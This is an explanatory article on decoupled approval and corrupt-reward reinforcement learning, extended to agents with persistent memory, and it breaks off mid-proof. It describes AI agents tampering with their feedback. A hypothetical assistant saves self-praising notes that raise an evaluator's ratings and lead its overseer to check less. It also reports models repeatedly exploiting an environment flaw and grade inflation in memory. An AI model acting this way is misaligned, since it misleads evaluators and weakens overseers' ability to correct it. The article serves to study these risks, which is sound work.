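# Decoupled approval for agents with persistent memory

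## What can an agent's saved notes do to its later feedback?

Decoupled approval trains agents on ratings of their actions. Training draws two actions separately, one for the evaluator to rate and one for the agent to carry out, so carrying out an action cannot improve that action's own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method for agents that can influence the process that produces their feedback. Many language agents have since gained the ability to save notes that persist after a conversation ends, and whoever later rates or supervises an agent may read its notes.

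### How ratings change a policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through trial and feedback. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent meets a situation, draws an action from its policy, and receives a number as feedback. The training procedure then adjusts the policy so that actions with high numbers become more probable. In the policy-gradient family of methods, the adjustment is

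$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $d$ for the feedback and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes $a$ more probable, and $d$ scales the step. The formula doesn't include the reason for the feedback, so good work and a misled evaluator lead to the same update if they lead to the same $d$.

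The feedback is usually a reward for what has just happened. To credit an action for a later payoff, training adds up the rewards that follow it, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Approval instead rates a single action, taking its long-run consequences into account. Uesato and colleagues require only that approval order the options correctly, meaning that if the evaluator prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$ in situation $s$, then $a_1$ gets the higher rating. Because the rating already accounts for later consequences, training can set $\gamma$ to zero and reinforce each action on its own rating alone, which is called myopic optimisation. This is demanding for the evaluator, who has to know the environment well enough to predict where an action leads, and the theory assumes that the evaluator does.

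### Tampering

Standard reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent receives the feedback the evaluator meant to give. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption by separating true feedback from observed feedback, which can also depend on the state of the world. Tampering is behaviour that makes the observed feedback differ from the feedback the evaluator would otherwise have given. The paper's main example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It may get better ratings by steering the user towards addictive games, because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy.

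An agent can tamper with its feedback without changing the rating directly. In the formal version of the example, the gap between the user's reported and idealised preferences depends on the user's mental state and on biases in the information available to the user. If the evaluator consults the agent's saved notes, those notes are part of that information.

Kumar and colleagues describe conditions that make tampering more likely, and two of them fit saved notes fairly well. The first is overlap between the feedback mechanism and the things the agent must handle for its task. An assistant that must keep notes cannot avoid the note store. The second is persistence, because a lasting effect on feedback is a more attractive target for optimisation than a passing one. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to maintain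 the feedback mechanism.

### Persistent memory in current agents

A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the agent keeps only its persistent memory, which is the text or files that carry over to later sessions. A memory write is any action that adds, changes or deletes something in that memory.

Some agents have no persistent memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, lists five that treat each task as independent, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. It also lists five command-line agents with persistent memory, although Aider's memory includes a configuration file that the user writes and the agent never updates.

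Agents differ in who writes their notes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the user's instructions along with notes it writes for itself, and this note-writing is on by default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. In OpenAI's Codex, a background process turns earlier sessions into memory files once those sessions have been idle long enough, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) uses a separate note-taking agent, which also records errors and abandoned strategies. Anthropic has added a scheduled process called "dreaming" that goes over past sessions and reorganises the memory store between sessions. Developers can let it change the store automatically or review the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

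The notes are mostly ordinary files. Claude Code keeps one memory directory per project on the user's machine, where the user can read, edit or delete anything. With the tool that Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents, the model only requests file operations, and the developer's application executes them on storage the developer controls, so the developer can inspect or refuse a write.

Saved notes return to an agent's context through automatic loading or retrieval. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index file, whichever is less, and it opens more detailed files only when it needs them. Retrieval returns text in response to a search, as when paying users of the Claude chat apps prompt the model to search their past conversations. The difference matters for feedback because an automatically loaded line reaches every later session of the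 project, including sessions on unrelated tasks, while any other line has an effect only if the agent opens its file or a search returns it.

### An assistant that writes about itself

Suppose an assistant maintains a small firm's invoicing software and saves a note at the end of each session. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses a similar prompt, in which the assistant will remember only what is in its notebook and must add, rewrite or delete entries after every conversation. Suppose also that a second model, the evaluator, rates the assistant's work, that training uses those ratings, and that the evaluator can open the saved notes.

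Suppose the assistant has fixed a rounding error, but the export to the accounting package still fails. It could save an accurate note: "Rounding fixed. Export still fails on credit notes, cause unknown." Or it could save this: "Good progress on rounding and export. This assistant's work is consistently reliable and needs little checking."

This set-up is close to existing products. Anthropic offers developers a separate grader that judges an agent's output against a written rubric in its own context window, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the grade. One customer, Every, has drafts scored against its editorial principles and the user's voice, and Anthropic reports that both come from memory. There is no sign that Every's agent praises itself in that memory, but a fresh context window only keeps out reasoning from the current session, not text saved to memory earlier.

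### Evaluator, overseer and later self

A note affects a rating most directly when the evaluator reads it. In the next session, the assistant proposes a repair for the export. The evaluator searches the store for context, finds the praise, and gives the repair 0.9 where it would otherwise have given 0.5.

Known weaknesses of model judges make this plausible. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that the most serious error such judges make is to pass a run in which the agent narrates a plan and ends with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges of program code over-reward descriptive comments and clean structure, and includes a case where the model gave 4 out of 5 and a human gave 2. In both papers, the persuasive text is part of the work being judged.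 A note from an earlier session is less directly connected to that work, so these findings show that judges are susceptible to persuasive text, but not how much a saved note would affect them. *AgentEvolver* (2026) sensibly limits how much such a note should count, on the grounds that repeating a model-written claim of success creates no independent evidence.

The overseer is the person or system that supervises the agent in use and can correct or stop it. Even if the overseer never rates the agent for training, a note can change the feedback by changing what the overseer looks at. If the manager of the invoicing firm reads in a note that the assistant needs little checking, and so checks less, the manager will find fewer faults. A developer who later trains on the manager's corrections will then have fewer of them, and the missing corrections will look like good performance. Some products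 give overseers a partial remedy. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that traces each memory to the agent and session it came from, and a way to restore earlier versions. The manager could discover that the assistant wrote the note about itself, but only if they open the log.

The agent also reads the note in later sessions, so the note can affect feedback by changing the agent's behaviour. An accurate note about the failing export saves the agent an hour in the next session, and its better work earns a better rating. This is not tampering, because the evaluator gives the rating the work deserves. A false note that the export works leads to worse work and, if the evaluator is alert, a lower rating. Tampering occurs when the note steers the agent towards misleading the evaluator in later sessions, for example by recommending that every report end with a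 confident confirmation.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played runs of ten word games in an environment with an exploitable flaw, carrying memory from game to game. Models often needed several games to find the flaw, but a model that had exploited it once almost always did so again. This does not show that memory caused the repetition, since a model that exploits a flaw once may simply be inclined to do so.

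In some systems, the model that later uses the saved notes also gives the feedback. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study agents that grade their own past episodes, store the grades, and reuse the episodes in similar tasks. If an agent gets an episode wrong but grades it too highly, it then uses that episode as a trusted example.

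### Mistakes, outside text and rewarded notes

A harmful note can start as a mistake, because agents tend to write down more than they were told. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared chats with and without a passing remark by the user. The notes of five assistants mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78 to 100% of cases with the remark, and in 0 to 5% without it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during small chores, and a model judge rated 93% of the 599 resulting notes as broader than the instruction. By the paper's definition, these interactions neither requested nor rewarded the harm that followed. The inflated grades that Asadolahi and colleagues describe are another such case. They act like a reward inside the memory store, but the model's weights stay fixed, so no training step has taught the agent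 to inflate them.

The note can also come from an outsider. The agent may copy text from a web page or a supplier's email into its store, by accident or because an attacker planned it. OpenAI offers a Codex setting that excludes any session with web searches or external tool calls from memory generation. This keeps out much of the text from outsiders, but also anything useful from those sessions.

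Training itself is the remaining cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the evaluator, judging the two invoicing notes on their merits, would give the accurate note 0.6 and the flattering one 0.4. The next session's work gets 0.5 if the store holds the accurate note and 0.9 if it holds the flattering one. If training passes credit back to the memory write, the accurate note earns a total of $0.6 + 0.5\gamma$ and the flattering one $0.4 + 0.9\gamma$. When $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, the flattering note has the higher total, and each round of training makes the agent more likely to write it, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

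Asadolahi and colleagues point to a growing line of work that uses reinforcement learning on task outcomes to train agents in what to store, retrieve or discard. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) trains a memory manager to update a store and extract from it. Its training runs start from a fixed version of the store, and the store evolves freely from session to session only in the benchmark evaluation. With this reset, a note from one training run has no obvious way to reach the next. The incentive in the invoicing example arises only if the store carries over between rated sessions and the evaluator reads it.

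Only this last cause is an incentive, so it is the only one that a change in the training rule can remove. Further training might make an agent more careful about scope or harder to fool, but it would do so by improving the agent's skill. The text of a note rarely shows which cause produced it, because a careless summary can match a boast that training rewarded word for word. Comparing agents that differ only in how they learned is more informative.

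### Where decoupled approval might fail

At first sight, decoupled approval should still remove the incentive to tamper when the agent can save notes that evaluators, overseers or the agent itself will read later. Myopic optimisation sets $\gamma$ to zero, so the next session's 0.9 does not reinforce saving the flattering note. Drawing the action taken separately from the action rated addresses the other danger, that the evaluator reads a note the agent has just saved and rates that same note under its influence.

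But the note stays in the store. When the next session ends, the evaluator has to rate a new proposed note with the old one still in view, and separate draws within the new session do not undo what an earlier session wrote. The guarantee that Uesato and colleagues prove covers corruption that shifts every rating in a given situation by the same amount, so much depends on how the old note changes the ratings. General praise of the assistant might raise the ratings of accurate and flattering proposals roughly equally, which would keep their order the same. A note such as "Summaries that stress the assistant's reliability have proved the most useful" would raise the ratings of flattering proposals more. No published experiment appears to have applied decoupled approval to memory writes, so any answer for now has to rely on the definitions and on experiments with related problems.

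## When can an agent learn from feedback that may be corrupted?

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out much of the theory that decoupled approval builds on. They study ordinary reward, which depends on the agent's state, instead of approval. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. The question is whether the robot could ever learn that the shower is worth little.

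### The corrupt reward decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. The result is the corrupt reward Markov decision process,

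$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are finite sets of states and actions, $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the rule for moving between states. The true reward of state $s$ is $\dot{R}(s)$. The agent sees only the observed reward,

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

The subscript in $C_s$ means the corruption depends on the state. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, but in the kitchen, where the sensor works, it leaves the true reward unchanged.

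Most reinforcement learning methods can cope with random noise, because errors in both directions cancel out over many visits. The error in the shower always points the same way, so the robot reads 1 however often it visits. The model also covers cases where the score is accurate but doesn't measure what the designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues apply it to a boat-racing agent that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, while losing every race.

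The theorems use regret to measure failure. Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start, and worst-case regret, which the theorems concern, is the largest regret across all the environments the agent might be in. This standard is strict because a robot could do well in most houses and still have high worst-case regret if it does very badly in one.

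### Two worlds with the same observations

Theorem 11, the No Free Lunch theorem, covers the case where nobody knows anything about the corruption. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. The mirror world has the true reward $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and a corruption function that undoes the change, $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both:

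$$C^-_s(1 - \dot{R}(s)) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)) = \hat{R}(s)$$

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. In one world, the true rewards are 0 for showering and 0.6 for baking. In the mirror world, they are 1 and 0.4. Always baking loses 0.6 per step in the mirror world and nothing in the first, while always showering does the reverse. Splitting time equally loses 0.3 per step in each. No policy can bring its larger loss below 0.3, because every policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, which means its losses add up to 0.6. More exploration doesn't help, because both worlds always produce the same observed rewards.

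Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. But a similar problem arises when only some observations are false. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) constructs two worlds that each have one state and one action but differ in their true average reward. An adversary who replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reward observations can make both worlds produce the same distribution of observations. The learner's estimate is then wrong in at least one of the worlds, however much data it collects.

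### Treating reward as evidence

A more careful agent than the robot would treat the sensor reading as evidence about the true reward, rather than pursue the reading itself. It would avoid the shower if it concluded that the reading there was probably false. Everitt and colleagues examine a Bayesian agent of this kind, which starts with probabilities for the different possible environments, updates them on what it observes, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward.

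Further assumptions limit the corruption and make the agent's task easier. Some states are safe, such as the lab where the designers have checked the sensor, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state as long as it likes. High true rewards are also common: at most half of the risky states have a true reward below 0.5, at most a tenth have one below 0.1, and so on.

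Even so, by Theorem 16, the Bayesian agent can do as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward. When $q$ is at least 2, there are sets of environments that satisfy all these restrictions and in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{\text{risky}}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}^{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. The maximum possible is 1.

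For example, ten risky rooms might have reward readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the room that reads 1.0. But in one possible world, that room is really worth 0.1, the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1.0, and the other eight readings are correct. Only two rooms are corrupt, yet the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. The Bayesian agent may settle in the room that reads 0.9 instead, because it suspects that the 1.0 is corrupt. But in another possible world, also with two corrupt rooms, the 0.9 is false. The argument requires the agent to have one clear favourite after it has explored every room, and it will have one for nearly every choice of starting probabilities.

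The Bayesian agent reasons correctly, but no data it can observe would let it tell a false reading from a true one.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the agent that maximises observed reward, in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one goal tile with a true reward of 0.9. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ended up spending nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Over 100 runs of a million steps, its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was below 0.01.

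### Observing a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, every state is "self-observing" because the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state. The robot can check the shower's reward only with the sensor that the shower has short-circuited. Everitt and colleagues call a corrupt state "self-aggrandising" if its observed reward is much higher than its true reward. The agent can't use observations from other states to correct that false reading.

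The proposed remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. A robot, for example, could stand in the kitchen, where its sensors work, and ask a person whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Formally, an agent in state $s$ receives a pair $\langle s', \hat{R}_s(s') \rangle$, where $s'$ is a randomly drawn state and $\hat{R}_s(s')$ is the reward of $s'$ as observed from $s$. If the agent can't observe $s'$ from $s$, the reading is blank, written #. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reading of another state is blank.

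The No Free Lunch theorem still applies to decoupled feedback without further assumptions, because all the readings could be false in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues therefore adapt their earlier restriction, assuming that every reading taken in a safe state is correct or blank and that at most $q$ of the risky states give any false readings. Corruption then depends on where the agent takes the reading. This assumption suits a sensor that fails only in certain places, such as the shower, but not a person who wrongly believes that robots should stand in showers, because that person gives the same wrong answer in every room.

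Their Example 18 shows how much the extra readings help. There are two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it reads 0 for $s_1$ while in $s_1$, and 1 for $s_2$ while in $s_2$. With decoupled feedback, it reads 0 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$ in each of the two states. For each possible pair of true rewards, the table lists the states that would have to be corrupt to produce these readings.

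| True rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Corrupt states, given ordinary feedback | Corrupt states, given decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | $s_2$ | both |
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |
| 1 and 1 | $s_1$ | both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the agent can rule out any row that requires both to be corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only the row where the true rewards are 1 for $s_1$ and 0 for $s_2$. Three possibilities remain, so the agent can't tell whether $s_1$ is worth less than $s_2$ or the same. With decoupled feedback, the only remaining possibility is 0 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$, so the agent knows both true rewards.

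This works because the two sets of readings agree. If the agent had read 1 for $s_2$ in one place and 0 in the other, it would know that one of the places was corrupt but not which. Two places are therefore enough if their readings happen to agree, but a guarantee requires more places.

### More than twice as many observers as corrupt states

Theorem 19 gives the guarantee. Let $\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ be the set of states from which the agent can observe the reward of $s'$. Suppose that the agent can reach every state from every other, that the set of possible environments is countable, and that the restriction on corruption holds with at most $q$ corrupt states. Suppose also that every state $s'$ meets at least one of these conditions:

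- $\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'} \cap \mathcal{S}^{\text{safe}} \neq \emptyset$, so the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from at least one safe state.
- $|\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'}| > 2q$, so the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

Then there is a policy that learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps.

If the agent can observe $s'$ from a safe state, it can trust that reading. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among its readings. At most $q$ of them are false, so with more than $2q$ readings at least $q+1$ are correct. Correct readings all give the same value, so they form the majority even if the false ones agree with each other. With two corrupt states, five readings split three to two at worst, whereas four could tie. Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent identified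 corrupt states one at a time and then ignored their readings.

The theorem doesn't promise fast learning. Its proof lets the agent wander at random until it has taken every available reading, and the resulting bound on the expected time is

$$4 D\, |\mathcal{A}|^{2D}\, |\mathcal{S}|^3$$

where $D$ is the expected time needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. For ten states, two actions and $D = 10$, this comes to about 42 billion steps. A sensible explorer would need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't describe one.

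Theorem 20 shows that, under the conditions of Theorem 19, the Bayesian agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time. The proof compares it with a second agent that explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, an existing algorithm for environments without corruption. Exploration adds a limited amount of regret, and UCRL2's total regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of time, so the second agent's average regret falls to zero. The Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected regret under its own beliefs. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in some environment it considered possible, its expected regret would eventually exceed the second agent's, which contradicts that choice. The same agent fails in Theorem 16 because the feedback there is not decoupled.

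Both theorems assume that the agent draws the right conclusions from its data, and real models may not. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the two-worlds problem into a game for language models. A source reports the payouts of two options. After round four, the payouts may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither may. The prompt includes one verified record that shows both the true and the reported result of a single round. This record works like a reading from a safe state, and because a source that starts reversing results continues to do so, it is enough to determine whether the source is reversing them.

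Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, identified every lying source, but it also called an honest source a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. It always answered correctly when the prompt stated the answer. The model had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason in writing first, so the result may not apply to newer models that can. It still shows that an agent can have enough data and reach the wrong conclusion.

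### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Everitt and colleagues use Theorem 19 to compare four ways of learning what people value. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's condition only when there is no corruption, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching a person act, is a borderline case. A person's action mainly gives information about states a few steps away, so there may be too few states from which the agent can learn about a given state. In one example with two states, the agent always misreads the person's action in one of them, the corrupt state, and the person's actions in the other don't show which state the person prefers. The agent concludes that the person likes the corrupt state and stays there permanently.

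Learning from stories does better, because an agent can hear a story in many places and a story can describe almost any situation. Even if the agent finds a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness, stories from elsewhere can outweigh them. In the version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning that Everitt and colleagues consider, the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation. Giving these evaluations in the lab meets the safe-state condition. They expect an agent that combines several sources to be the safest.

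The favourable conclusion about stories and human evaluations applies only to errors in how the information reaches the agent. If the evaluator is biased, or someone has chosen the stories to push one view, the same error can appear throughout the data and win the majority vote.

### Learning without enough observers

Other assumptions can help agents that will never have enough observers. Everitt and colleagues propose quantilisation for agents that receive only ordinary reward. The agent picks at random from all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If the environment is as favourable as in Theorem 16 and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. In the grid experiment, the best thresholds tried gave an average true reward of 0.38 with one goal tile and 0.77 with four,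 although results varied widely between runs. The method depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

The pattern of rewards can also reveal corruption. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true reward changes smoothly between neighbouring states, while corruption produces sharp spikes. An agent that observed a reward of 1 in a shower and 0.3 in the rooms beside it could then detect the corruption without decoupled feedback. The assumption is strong, since a state with high true reward and ordinary neighbours would look corrupt too.

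*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) limits the total number of corruptions, $C$, instead of the number of corrupt states. Its regret bound grows with $C$ times the square root of the running time, so a fixed number of corruptions matters less over time. The bound suits a brief fault or attack, but it soon becomes useless for a robot that returns to the shower every day, because each visit adds a corruption.

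An agent might also avoid corrupt states altogether. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), the agent can hand a decision to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that leads from an uncorrupted state to a corrupted one, but it needs only some chance of choosing a nearly optimal action. Average regret then approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Kosoy acknowledges that these requirements are unrealistic for human advisors, who would already have to be able to avoid every catastrophe.

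Theorem 19 also requires at least one observer for every state. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* and let some rewards stay hidden forever. Their algorithm explores until it has had a reasonable chance to see each reward, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen. In their example, the agent gives up on a path that may lead to treasure or to a snake and takes a smaller prize it can see. They prove that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially, a large improvement on the exponential bound of Theorem 19. But they assume that every reward the agent sees is true, so the algorithm handles missing feedback but not false feedback.

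Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. They leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can change that function, which might happen if the agent leaves a note that sways a later evaluator. Uesato and colleagues likewise accept that learning is impossible under arbitrary corruption, because an evaluator's ratings carry no information if something always overwrites them with the same number. Their method applies decoupling to actions instead of states.

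## How does decoupled approval work?

Decoupled approval builds on an earlier proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for approval-directed agents. These agents choose the action that a human operator would rate highest on reflection, rather than pursuing a goal. Rating an action is easier for the operator than judging a whole possible future. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The operator can rate the choices without knowing where the diamond is, by judging which box is more likely to contain it given what the agent knows.

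### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* sets out a version simple enough to program. It uses two learning algorithms, a proposer and a challenger:

1. The proposer suggests an action. With a probability of 99%, the agent carries it out and nobody rates it.
2. In the other 1% of cases, the challenger decides whether to object. If it doesn't, the agent carries out the action, and the proposer again gets no rating.
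3. If the challenger objects, the human operator examines the action and can call on other approval-directed agents to look for faults in it. The operator gives the proposer a score of 1 or −1 for the action, and gives the challenger 1 or −1 for the objection.
4. The agent drops the action without carrying it out, and the proposer suggests a new one.

The operator scores only proposals that the agent then drops, so the effects of carrying out a proposal can't affect its score. The proposer trains on those scores alone and makes each suggestion before anyone knows whether the operator will review it, so it learns to suggest what the operator would approve of in a review. Christiano also treats writing down information and forgetting part of the history as actions, which the operator rates like any others.

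The procedure doesn't prevent the proposal itself from manipulating the operator. As Arbital acknowledges, training could favour actions whose descriptions distort the operator's judgement as soon as the operator reads them. Some safety researchers think this rules the approach out.

Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a form of approval direction in which the rated action and the executed action come from the same policy. Everitt and colleagues had proposed feedback about randomly drawn states. In decoupled approval, the evaluator instead gives feedback about the agent's current state, and so focuses on situations the agent meets. When they announced the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues also related it to counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems that never train on an answer a human supervisor has seen.

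### The corrupt feedback decision process

The formal setting is the corrupt feedback Markov decision process, which Kumar and colleagues define as

$$\mu = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{K}, p, f, r, \gamma, c)$$

The sets $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$, $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{K}$ contain the possible states, actions, feedback and queries. The starting state is drawn from $p$, and $f$ gives the probability of each next state. The true reward is $r$, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and the corruption function is $c$.

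At each step, the agent is in a state $S_t$, carries out an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$. The evaluator responds to the query with the true feedback,

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$$

but the agent receives only the observed feedback,

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

The true feedback depends on the state before the action, while the corruption depends on the state after it. An executed action can therefore corrupt the feedback that arrives in the same step.

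Kumar and colleagues separate two jobs that the standard model combines. Whoever defines the task fixes the true reward $r$, which measures how well the agent does, while the agent's designer chooses the feedback function $\delta$, which provides what the agent learns from. This is why $\delta$ isn't part of the decision process. A designer who submits the executed action as the query and sets $\delta = r$ gets ordinary reinforcement learning. $\delta$ could instead return a demonstration of what a person would do. In decoupled approval, the query is an action and $\delta$ returns its approval as a number. A policy is approval-optimal if it has the highest possible expected approval in every state.

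Because no method can learn under arbitrary corruption, Uesato and colleagues restrict the corruption function to

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s$$

Here $c_s$ is a fixed offset for each state $s$. The paper calls this additive query-independent corruption. In its example, an agent can press a button to raise its feedback score. Pressing the button changes the state, and the new state determines the offset, but the offset is the same whichever action the query is about. This restriction excludes the mirror world of the No Free Lunch theorem, because adding the same number to two ratings never changes which is higher.

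### Three ways to rate an action

The smallest example Uesato and colleagues give, Example D9, has two actions, $x^0$ and $x^1$, and two states with the same names. Each action leads to the state with its name. The evaluator's true approval is 1 for $x^0$ and 0 for $x^1$ in either state. The offset is 0 in state $x^0$ and 10 in state $x^1$. One can think of $x^0$ as doing the task and $x^1$ as pressing the button.

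The standard procedure rates the action the agent has just carried out. Doing the task then brings an observed rating of 1, and pressing the button brings $0 + 10 = 10$, so training teaches the agent to press the button. In general, this procedure favours the action with the highest value of

$$\delta(s, a) + \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s, a)\, c_{s'}$$

The sum over every possible next state $s'$ is the expected corruption that the action causes. Corruption can do harm even when it isn't certain. Suppose an unwanted action makes a corrupted state 10 percentage points more likely than the best action does, and the evaluator rates the unwanted action 1 point lower. Training then favors the unwanted action if the offset in that state is above 10.

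The evaluator could instead rate the action before the agent carries it out, which Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval. The agent sends a text description of its proposed action and waits for a person to score it before acting. If nothing has already corrupted the feedback, the ratings in Example D9 are 1 for the task and 0 for the button. The agent may still press the button, but by then it has already received the rating that trains it. The drawback is that the agent has to wait for a person at every step.

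Decoupled approval removes the wait, because the evaluator can rate the separately drawn query action at any convenient time. If the agent presses the button with probability $p$, the average offset is $10p$ for both queries. The average observed rating is then $1 + 10p$ for the task and $10p$ for the button, so the task rates 1 higher on average however often the agent presses it.

| Procedure | Observed rating of the task | Observed rating of the button |
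|---|---|---|
| Rate the executed action | 1 | 10 |
| Rate the action before execution | 1 | 0 |
| Rate a separately drawn query action (average for $p = 0.5$) | 6 | 5 |

The evaluator in this example gives pressing the button a 0 because it does nothing for the task. The evaluator doesn't need to know that the button tampers with the ratings. Uesato and colleagues call such an evaluator tampering-agnostic, and consider this an advantage over methods that penalise tampering, because an evaluator is unlikely to recognise every form tampering could take. But because the evaluator doesn't penalise tampering, the method only removes a reason to tamper. If an action corrupts the feedback and is also useful for the task, the evaluator will rate it highly and the agent will learn to take it.

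### The policy-gradient algorithm

Decoupled approval policy gradients, or DA-PG, adds one draw to the standard policy-gradient method. It starts with parameters $\theta_0 = 0$ and repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ to carry out from $\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid s)$, and separately draw a query action $k$ from the same distribution.
3. Carry out $a$. The world moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities given by $f(s, a)$, and the agent receives the observed approval $\tilde{d} = c(s', k, \delta(s, k))$.
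4. Update the parameters by the usual rule, but with the query action and the observed approval:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, [\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]\, \tilde{d}$$

The update changes the probability of the query action $k$. The executed action $a$ affects the update only through $s'$, and so only through the corruption. Setting $k = a$ in the second step reduces the algorithm to ordinary policy gradients with approval as the feedback.

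The update also leaves out all later ratings, which makes it myopic. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval but without decoupling. It proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the states or rewards of later steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all of them. The myopic agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results from the action. In Example D9, the button corrupts the rating in the same step, so myopic optimisation alone doesn't help.

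Myopic optimisation can also miss excellent plans, because the agent learns only plans whose steps look good to the evaluator in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game.

### Why the shared offset cancels out

Under additive query-independent corruption, DA-PG has the same expected update as approval-based policy gradients without corruption (Proposition 7). This holds in every state and for every policy.

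The proof begins by writing the observed approval as the true approval plus the offset, and splitting the expectation in two:

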